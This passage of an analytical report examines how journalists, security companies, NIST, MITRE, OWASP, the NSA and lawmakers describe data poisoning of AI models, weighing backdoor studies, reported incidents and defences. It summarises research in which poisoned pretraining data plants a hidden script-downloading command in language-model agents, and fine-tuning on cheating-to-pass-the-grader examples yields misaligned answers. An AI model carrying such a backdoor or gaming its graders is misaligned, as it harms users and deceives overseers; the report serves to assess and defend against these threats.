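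Mirjalili goes further in *Poisoned AI could be the future of digital security risks*, writing that artists' poisoning ensures that "any AI model that scrapes their work will produce distorted or unusable results". Even Nightshade's developers did not find this; they needed dozens of poisoned pictures to corrupt a single subject. One artist's portfolio among billions of pictures would probably have no visible effect, so an artist who relied on Mirjalili's description might take a risk they would otherwise avoid.

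### Which early warnings held up

The alarm in October 2025 had a sound basis, because the study gave good reason to abandon the common assumption that a huge corpus protects a model by diluting the poison. Mavroudis told Nolan that defenders should no longer assume "the data set size is enough to protect them". That advice follows from the experiments even if the number of poisoned documents an attack needs turns out to grow slowly with the size of the model.

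Several articles also predicted that attackers could plant something worse than gibberish. Techzine mentioned vulnerable code and leaks of sensitive information, and TechRadar mentioned hidden instructions that bypass safety systems. In 2026, Hu and colleagues showed that poisoned pretraining data can plant a harmful action, in their case a command that downloads and runs a script, and that the backdoor can survive clean post-training. This supports the general prediction, though the articles named different behaviours.

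Hu and colleagues' study does not support the idea that 250 documents are enough for such an attack. Their strongest result took about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, their agent produced the command for only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns against assuming that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data, and that warning still applies.

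The prediction that larger models are easier to poison has partial support. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors were stronger in larger models, but Graf and colleagues found that planted preferences faded more in larger models. Hu and colleagues, whose largest model had only 4 billion parameters, say the most consequential open question is how persistence changes with model size.

Graf and colleagues' filter tests also make Tangermann's assumption that companies would collect poisoned pages look more reasonable, although an attacker would need thousands of posts. But neither Graf and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues traced a poisoned page from the web to a working backdoor.

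Mavroudis's warning that a model could quietly become less helpful to one group remains largely untested. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command, which is easier to define and count than a slightly worse answer. Mavroudis also told Nolan there was "preliminary evidence" that training on clean data weakens what an attacker has planted. In results from 2026, clean training weakened the preferences planted by Graf and colleagues but not Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor.

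### What the word "poison" suggests

Researchers used "poisoning" as a technical term long before chatbots, so journalists didn't invent it. But the word also has associations with medicine and crime. Mirjalili (2025) points out in *What is AI poisoning?* that people most often connect it with the human body and the natural environment.

One association is that a tiny dose can do great harm. Harvey compared the 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, to a teaspoon of toxin in an Olympic swimming pool. Such a pool holds about 2.5 million litres, so the right amount is

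2,500,000 litres × 0.0000016 = 4 litres,

or about 800 teaspoons. That is still a small share, but the comparison makes it look hundreds of times smaller than it was.

PC Gamer compared the model to a Snow White who swallows whole orchards and succumbs to "just one bite from a tainted apple". This implies that one poisoned document is enough, but Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100. The article also describes a YouTube creator who hid gibberish in video subtitles, and suggests that more gibberish in the training data leads to more in the output, which is general damage rather than a backdoor.

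Souly and colleagues' results contradict the assumption that a larger training corpus needs proportionally more poison. That assumption would follow from comparing models to people, since the dose of a real poison needed to harm someone generally increases with body weight. If other researchers confirmed the result, heise wrote, the study would refute the idea that poisoning AI data is like "peeing in the ocean". That is a fair reading for a backdoor with a rare trigger, but the ocean is still a reasonable comparison for attempts to make a model worse in general.

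Diluting poisoned data with clean examples can make the poison more effective. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning a model on examples of cheating on programming tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. When the model trained on these examples alone, it gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time under that instruction, much like the model before fine-tuning. When they made up only 20% of the data and the rest were clean examples with a normal instruction, the rate rose to 16%. Dilution did not change the rate under a normal instruction.

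Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples supply a contrast. If every example contains the trigger, the model can learn to associate the behaviour with the task itself. If the training data also includes the task with neither the trigger nor the behaviour, the model can learn that the behaviour depends on the trigger. Unlike an ordinary poison, poisoned data can become more effective in this way when it is diluted. They tested small models on specially constructed data, so this doesn't mean that adding clean data is generally dangerous.

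Of the associations of the word "poisoning", hidden harm fits backdoors best. Nolan wrote that 250 documents can "secretly" produce a backdoor, and Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well on standard tests as clean ones. The association fits a crawler tarpit much less well, because anyone who opens the tarpit's pages can see that they are nonsense.

Contagion is a poor metaphor for data poisoning. Tangermann described a model that produces more gibberish as more "infected", but a poisoned model doesn't pass its backdoor to other models by interacting with them. The backdoor can spread if people build new models from a poisoned one, which is more like inheriting a fault than catching a disease.

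The word "poisoning" also covers attacks that never touch training data. 404 Media's *It is trivially easy to use Reddit to manipulate AI search* reports that Cornell researchers added "poisoned" text to Reddit comments as an AI search system retrieved them. 404 Media said they simulated this for ethical reasons instead of changing the live site. A reader who has also seen the word in an article about the 250 documents could easily assume that both attacks change the model, but the Reddit text affected only the answers that drew on it.

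## How industry and governments describe the threat

Companies that sell AI or security products often use "poisoning" even more broadly than journalists do. Some of their guides apply the word to web searches, stored conversations and ordinary software flaws. Governments and standards bodies define it more carefully, but few of their documents distinguish attacks that have happened from attacks that researchers have only shown to be possible.

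### What company guides count as poisoning

Oracle, which sells cloud computing and AI services, has one of the broadest definitions. In Oracle's *What Is AI Poisoning? A Guide* (2025), Erickson defines AI poisoning as contaminating a system's training data or "exploiting vulnerabilities in its supporting architecture". The second part would cover almost any break-in, including stealing customer data from a chatbot without tampering with its training.

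Erickson names serious harms, such as a fraud detector that has learned to ignore certain transactions or a medical system that gives wrong diagnoses. Erickson writes that security researchers have shown such corruption to be possible, but cites no study or incident when explaining the threat, and readers can't tell from the guide how likely any of these harms is. The guide also links to Oracle's own AI services and offers a free ebook. A commercial motive doesn't make the warning wrong, and some of the advice is sensible, such as vetting data from web scrapes.

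Other guides extend the definition to stages after training. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, covers pretraining, fine-tuning and "embedding" data in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent texts, and search software uses them to find relevant documents. Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* replaces the embedding stage with "retrieval from external sources", although OWASP has a separate entry for weaknesses in embeddings and retrieval. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* calls the usual focus on training "two stages short" and counts four stages at which an attacker can poison data.

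A broad definition of data poisoning is defensible, because a false answer does the same harm whether the chatbot learned it in training or found it in a search. But evidence about one attack doesn't carry over to another, and neither do the remedies. Removing a false page stops a chatbot from finding it, but doesn't correct a model already trained on it.

*What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports a recent warning from Forcepoint, a security company, about "memory poisoning", in which attackers plant false facts or instructions in the notes an AI assistant keeps between conversations. Such an attack deserves attention because it can last for weeks and affect conversations in which the attacker has no part. But it is closer to prompt injection than to data poisoning, because it does not change the model's weights and the user can undo it by deleting the note.

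Some guides are also unclear about who is vulnerable. IBM's *What is data poisoning?* warns that backdoors can be especially harmful in open-source models because access to their training data may be less restricted. But read access to a published dataset doesn't let a stranger change it. Openness helps attackers test whether a text would pass the published filters, but it also lets outsiders search the training data for poison, which they can't do with a closed model.

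CyberDefenders, a security training firm, complains in its glossary entry *Data Poisoning* that other companies' guides list poisoning attacks "loosely", and sorts them by the attacker's objective instead. The entry overstates the problem when it says "There is no patch" for a poisoned model. In experiments, further training has weakened or removed some planted behaviour, though developers can't count on this if they don't know what an attacker planted.

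### Experiments under a "real-world" heading

Consultants and think tanks cite more research than most company guides do, but some of them present experiments as real-world incidents. Brooks (2026), who runs a consulting firm, wrote *Protecting the Integrity of AI* for a news site read by US government contractors. The article's section on "Real-World Examples of the Risks" opens with the 250-document experiments by Souly and colleagues, then turns to the medical misinformation that Alber and colleagues planted. Both teams poisoned only their own models, though Brooks accurately describes the first experiments as "controlled". Brooks also counts "unintentional contamination" as data poisoning, a definition that would include every honest mistake in a corpus.

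An advertisement in the middle of the article makes a much stronger claim than the article does. It promotes an intelligence conference the next day and says that nation-states "increasingly use data poisoning to corrupt the AI models" behind intelligence analysis. It gives no example or source.

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) makes a similar claim at book length. The Institute for National Security Studies, an Israeli think tank, published the memorandum with support from Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry. It calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and lists four "real-world" cases, but two of them are research demonstrations. One is Carlini and colleagues' work on expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots. In the other, from 2018, researchers poisoned their own model for predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, which changed the predicted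 doses for 75% of patients by an average of 93%.

Hershkovitz labels the Wikipedia and LAION cases as demonstrations in the detailed descriptions, but the executive summary is less clear. It refers to "Manipulations of Wikipedia and LAION" as if someone had tampered with both, but Carlini and colleagues edited no Wikipedia articles and altered only their own copy of LAION-400M.

The chapter on attackers has a more serious problem with its sources. Hershkovitz writes that "several recent poisoning incidents" on public model repositories trace back to contractors and firms aligned with states. The footnote cites mostly research papers and surveys, including *BadNets*, the 2017 laboratory study with the stop sign. To illustrate how states work with criminals on poisoning, Hershkovitz uses NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that spread destructive malware and did not involve training data. The claim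 that empirical studies "repeatedly" find poison detectors to be little better than chance rests on a single paper about code generators.

### Checking the usual incidents

The US standards agency, NIST, has a shorter and more careful list. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2 (NIST, 2025), names three documented attacks: the one on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, attempts to mistrain Gmail's spam filter, and one on VirusTotal, a service that identifies malware. The table adds the other cases that company guides and the Israeli memorandum mention most prominently.

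| Case | What happened | Is it data poisoning? | Was there a real attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users got a chatbot to post racist remarks | Probably, through live conversations | Yes |
| Gmail | Attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain the spam filter | Yes | Yes |
| VirusTotal | Someone submitted variants of a ransomware family, and the service misclassified it | Yes | Yes |
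| PoisonGPT, 2023 | A company edited an open model's weights and published the result | No | No, a demonstration |
| Warfarin, 2018 | Researchers poisoned their own dosage model | Yes | No |
| LAION-400M, 2023 | Researchers replaced images in their own copy | Yes | No |
| Pravda network | Websites copied pro-Russian articles in bulk | Possibly, if the operators are targeting training data | Yes, but no demonstrated effect on training |

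The first three show that outsiders do try to poison commercial products and have sometimes succeeded. NIST points out that all three systems kept learning from new data after release. An attacker could send samples to the live product and soon see the effect. An attacker who wants to poison a language model's pretraining has to publish text, wait months or years, and hope it gets through the filters.

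Tay is the most famous case and also the least clear. Hershkovitz reports that it posted more than 96,000 tweets in its first 16 hours, and that Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability but never said what the vulnerability was. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much it was just repeating.

OWASP lists PoisonGPT as a reference, and Hershkovitz also uses it as an example. To create it, the security company Mithril Security edited a few facts in an open model, so that it named the wrong person as the first to walk on the Moon, and uploaded the model under a name that resembled the original developer's. This showed that people may download a tampered model without noticing. But the company changed the weights directly, so the demonstration isn't evidence about whether poisoned web pages work.

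OWASP's references also include a report by the security company JFrog on malicious models with a "silent backdoor". The backdoor was conventional malware hidden in model files, not behavior the models had learned.

### Whether anyone has poisoned a commercial model's pretraining

None of these is a confirmed case in which an outsider changed a deployed commercial model through its pretraining corpus. The Pravda network comes closest. Hershkovitz states that the network "successfully poisons AI training data", and cites more than 1,900 links to its sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Those links show that the material reached a source developers train on, but not that any model learned from it.

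Carlini and colleagues (2023) and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also reported no known cases of the attacks they considered.

These are weak grounds for concluding that it has never happened. Developers of commercial models disclose little about their data, and a company that found a backdoor would have reasons to keep quiet. A well-made backdoor might also go unnoticed. Suppose that ten attacks had succeeded, and that each had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none of them had become public would be

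0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If each successful attack had an independent 5% chance of coming to light, the chance that 100 of them would all stay hidden would be about 0.6%. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. The lack of a confirmed case is compatible with a few hidden successes but harder to reconcile with the claim that successful attacks are common, unless almost none of them come to light.

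### Four reference documents

Security teams mostly take their definitions from a few reference documents. Besides OWASP's entry and NIST's taxonomy, these include MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) and the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). *ATLAS* is a regularly updated catalogue of attack techniques from MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

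| Document | Main routes it covers | Evidence | Separates real attacks from possible ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Poisoned training or embedding data, malicious model files | Hypothetical scenarios and a reading list | No |
| MITRE | Access to a training pipeline, poisoned datasets from suppliers | A rating for each technique | Partly |
| NIST | Scraped data, human feedback, poisoned models | Research papers and three incidents | Yes, but not in the section on generative AI |
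| NSA | Expired domains, Wikipedia snapshots, web crawls | Mainly one 2023 study | It claims only that attacks are feasible |

#### OWASP's list and MITRE's ratings

OWASP's entry is most useful as a checklist. It advises companies to track where data came from, vet their suppliers and keep records of changes to datasets. Its account of the attacks is less reliable. Two of its five scenarios involve prompt injection, and one of its listed risks, that users may type in confidential information which later leaks, is not an attack. Split-view poisoning and frontrunning exploit how people collect and download datasets before training starts, but OWASP writes that they "exploit model training dynamics".

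OWASP's suggestion to test models with "adversarial techniques, such as federated learning" could mislead companies, because federated learning is a training method. Many participants train a shared model on data that they keep to themselves, and a dishonest participant can send harmful updates. NIST reports that researchers designed most model-poisoning attacks for this setting, and Palo Alto Networks' *What Is a Data Poisoning Attack?* lists it as an area of concern.

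MITRE goes further than OWASP in grading its evidence. MITRE's ATLAS rates techniques as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized", a scale that appears to range from plausible in principle to used by real attackers. In the July 2026 version, "Training Data Poisoning" has the top rating, "Realized".

That rating is easy to misread because it covers predictive, generative and agentic AI together. An attack on a malware classifier is enough to justify it, and according to NIST, the VirusTotal case comes from MITRE's own records. A reader who looks up the risk to a language model's pretraining corpus will find the same rating, even though there is no confirmed attack on one. Separate ratings for each type of system, or for continuously updated products and pretrained models, would avoid the confusion.

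ATLAS rates hiding malware in model files as "Realized", but rates poisoning the model itself, so that it behaves differently, as only "Demonstrated". On this point, ATLAS fits the public record better than guides that treat the two as the same problem.

#### NIST's two assessments

NIST's taxonomy assesses the practicality of poisoning separately for predictive and generative AI. It calls poisoning attacks on predictive AI, which includes spam filters and image classifiers, "difficult to mount in the real world" because they require control over the training process. For generative AI, it writes that attacks "may be practical", since attackers need to control only a small portion of a dataset that developers scrape from many sources. Quoting only one of these assessments could overstate or understate the risk NIST describes.

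The second is more relevant to language models. The reason given for the first is also too strict. The people who attacked Tay and Gmail controlled only some of the data, not the training process. NIST itself defines the capability an attacker needs as control of "a subset of the training data".

NIST cites research rather than incidents in its account of generative AI, and consistently uses words like "could" and "may". It published the taxonomy in March 2025, before the three studies that now provide the best evidence on pretraining: Souly et al. on the number of documents, Graf et al. on filters, and Hu et al. on agents.

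The taxonomy describes the limits of defences more openly than most company guides do. Most methods for removing backdoors were built for image classifiers with fixed triggers, and cleaning the data works best when it contains a lot of poison. NIST also describes a theoretical result that no one can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. For example, if many documents in a corpus state that one company's systems need a particular installation script, they could be part of an attack like Hu and colleagues' or an accurate description of how the company installs its software.

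NIST's most practical advice may be to treat the model as an untrusted component and design the surrounding software so that a harmful output does little damage. NIST describes its taxonomy as voluntary guidance.

#### The agencies' data security guidance

The NSA and its partners wrote their guidance mainly for organisations that use AI. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies, and operators of national security systems and critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance covers attacks as well as accidental problems, such as duplicated data and gradual changes in the data a system processes.

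The guidance relies on Carlini and colleagues' study for its account of web-scale data poisoning. The agencies warn that effective techniques can cost as little as $60 but don't mention that this buys control of only about 0.01% of a dataset. They also repeat the estimate that attackers could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia but don't explain that attackers would have to try to edit every article to do so. They call the techniques "viable threats", which is fair for datasets that lack integrity checks, but they don't claim that anyone has used them.

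Checking files against cryptographic hashes is the best-supported advice in the document because it directly stops the expired-domain attack. The agencies tell downloaders to discard anything that fails the check, but they don't mention that this also throws away many images that have only been resized or converted to another format.

Other advice has aged badly or was doubtful from the start. The agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poison, for example by creating small variations of existing examples. Suppose a dataset has c clean examples and m poisoned ones, and a developer who can't tell them apart expands each into k versions. The poisoned share is then

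km / (kc + km) = m / (c + m),

exactly as before, but the number of poisoned examples has grown from m to km. If the number matters more than the share, as it did for Souly and colleagues' backdoor, this could make the attack stronger. Adding new and accurate text makes more sense against false claims, which is the problem the agencies were discussing, because a false claim may have to compete with true ones.

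The agencies also say that, as a rule of thumb, a sudden change in a system's performance suggests tampering, while a slow one suggests that the world has changed. This rule would miss a backdoor until its trigger appears, because performance doesn't change before then. It would also miss what Vectra AI's guide calls "slow-drip" poisoning, which spreads small corruptions over time so that no single change prompts a review.

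For crawled data, they recommend trusting material that appears on many websites, such as an image that has the same caption on each. This would stop an attacker who controls one site, but it would do little against an operation like the Pravda network, which publishes the same articles across dozens of sites. It could even favour those articles over accurate reporting that appears only once.

The agencies call filtering a web-scale corpus a "best-effort endeavor" and admit that they can't yet prescribe precise methods for it. If an organisation lacks the resources to check crawled data, they advise it not to use that data for now, and to ask model suppliers to certify that the suppliers' data is free of known compromises. Such a certificate would be useful, but it can't cover poisoned data that the supplier hasn't found.

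### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that name data poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, to have a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pretrained components (model poisoning).

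These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk systems that are built into products or serve as their safety components, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which analysed the proposal before it became law, found that it changed the timing of the obligations in Articles 9 to 15 but not their content.

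Article 15 of the EU AI Act names data poisoning but doesn't set a test for it, so the article's effect will depend largely on technical standards and on how regulators interpret "where appropriate". A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model will have to consider whether that model could be poisoned, but it usually can't inspect the training data. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The company could learn from this summary roughly where the data came from, but not whether anyone had tampered with it.

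US federal policy relies more on guidance and on the government's power as a customer. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, mentions data poisoning as a threat to the performance of AI systems. It makes the government responsible for protecting the systems it relies on, especially for national security, and asks defence and intelligence agencies to develop their own standards. It does not require private developers to check their training data.

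The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 is more binding. It requires the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering supply-chain risks such as data poisoning, and to apply the framework to contractors. Military suppliers may therefore have to address poisoning as a condition of their contracts, though this requirement does not extend to companies that sell the same models to the public.

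### The case for precaution

Officials can reasonably give advice before any attack is confirmed. Developers reuse crawled pages for years, so text planted today could end up in future models. Some precautions also take little effort and are useful for other reasons. Hashes catch corrupted downloads, and limits on what an agent may do protect against its ordinary mistakes.

A simple calculation shows what precaution does and doesn't justify. Let p be the yearly chance of an attack, L the loss if it succeeds, and r the share of the risk that a safeguard removes. The safeguard is worth its yearly cost C if

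p × r × L > C.

If an attack could cost a company $100 million and a safeguard halves the risk, a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack each year justifies spending up to $50,000 a year on the safeguard. A 1 in 10 chance justifies up to $5 million. The company can therefore justify cheap safeguards without knowing much about how likely an attack is, but showing that an attack is possible isn't enough to justify an expensive one.

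Claims that poisoning attacks are common raise the estimated probability of an attack without evidence. They may lead an organisation to spend money on detecting poisoned pretraining data that it could have spent on defending against manipulated search results or prompt injection, which are much easier for an outsider to carry out.

Hershkovitz's recommendations are more defensible than the memorandum's account of current attacks. They include assuming that some poisoning will occur and testing how analysts behave when an AI system gives plausible but unreliable answers. Governments could adopt both as planning measures even if no state had ever poisoned a model, because the same exercises would prepare analysts for ordinary model errors.

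### Dependence on the same data

Company guides tend to describe poisoning as an attack on one organisation's data. They give less space to data that many developers share, where a single successful attack could do much more damage. Many training corpora draw on Common Crawl, and developers can download ready-made ones such as FineWeb. An attacker who gets a document into one of these may reach several models without extra effort. Each developer's own estimate of the risk would leave out the harm to the others.

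The official documents recognise part of the problem. The NSA and its partners warn that a model can pass on the effects of compromised data to other models built from it. NIST notes that a weakness in one widely used model can affect many applications. But some of the recommended defences work only if the models involved are independent.

One such defence, which both the agencies and Oracle's guide suggest, is to combine several models and use the majority answer. The agencies reason that the poison may affect only some of the models. That is less likely if the models were all trained on the same web crawl, because the same poisoned pages could then affect most of them.

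NIST describes a stricter version in which the developer divides the training data into parts that don't overlap and trains one model on each, which guarantees that each poisoned document can affect only one model. If m documents are poisoned, at most m models are affected, so the clean models are certain to have a majority when there are more than 2m models in total. Protecting against 250 poisoned documents this way takes at least 501 models. This might be practical for small classifiers, but nobody is likely to pretrain 501 large language models, and long written answers are hard to put to a vote.

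Hershkovitz points out that human analysts and AI systems both draw on Wikipedia, scientific papers and public datasets, so both may rely on the same corrupted material. An analyst who checks a chatbot's answer against Wikipedia may be reading the page the error came from. To avoid this, the analyst would have to trace the claim to where it was first published, which takes longer than comparing two summaries.
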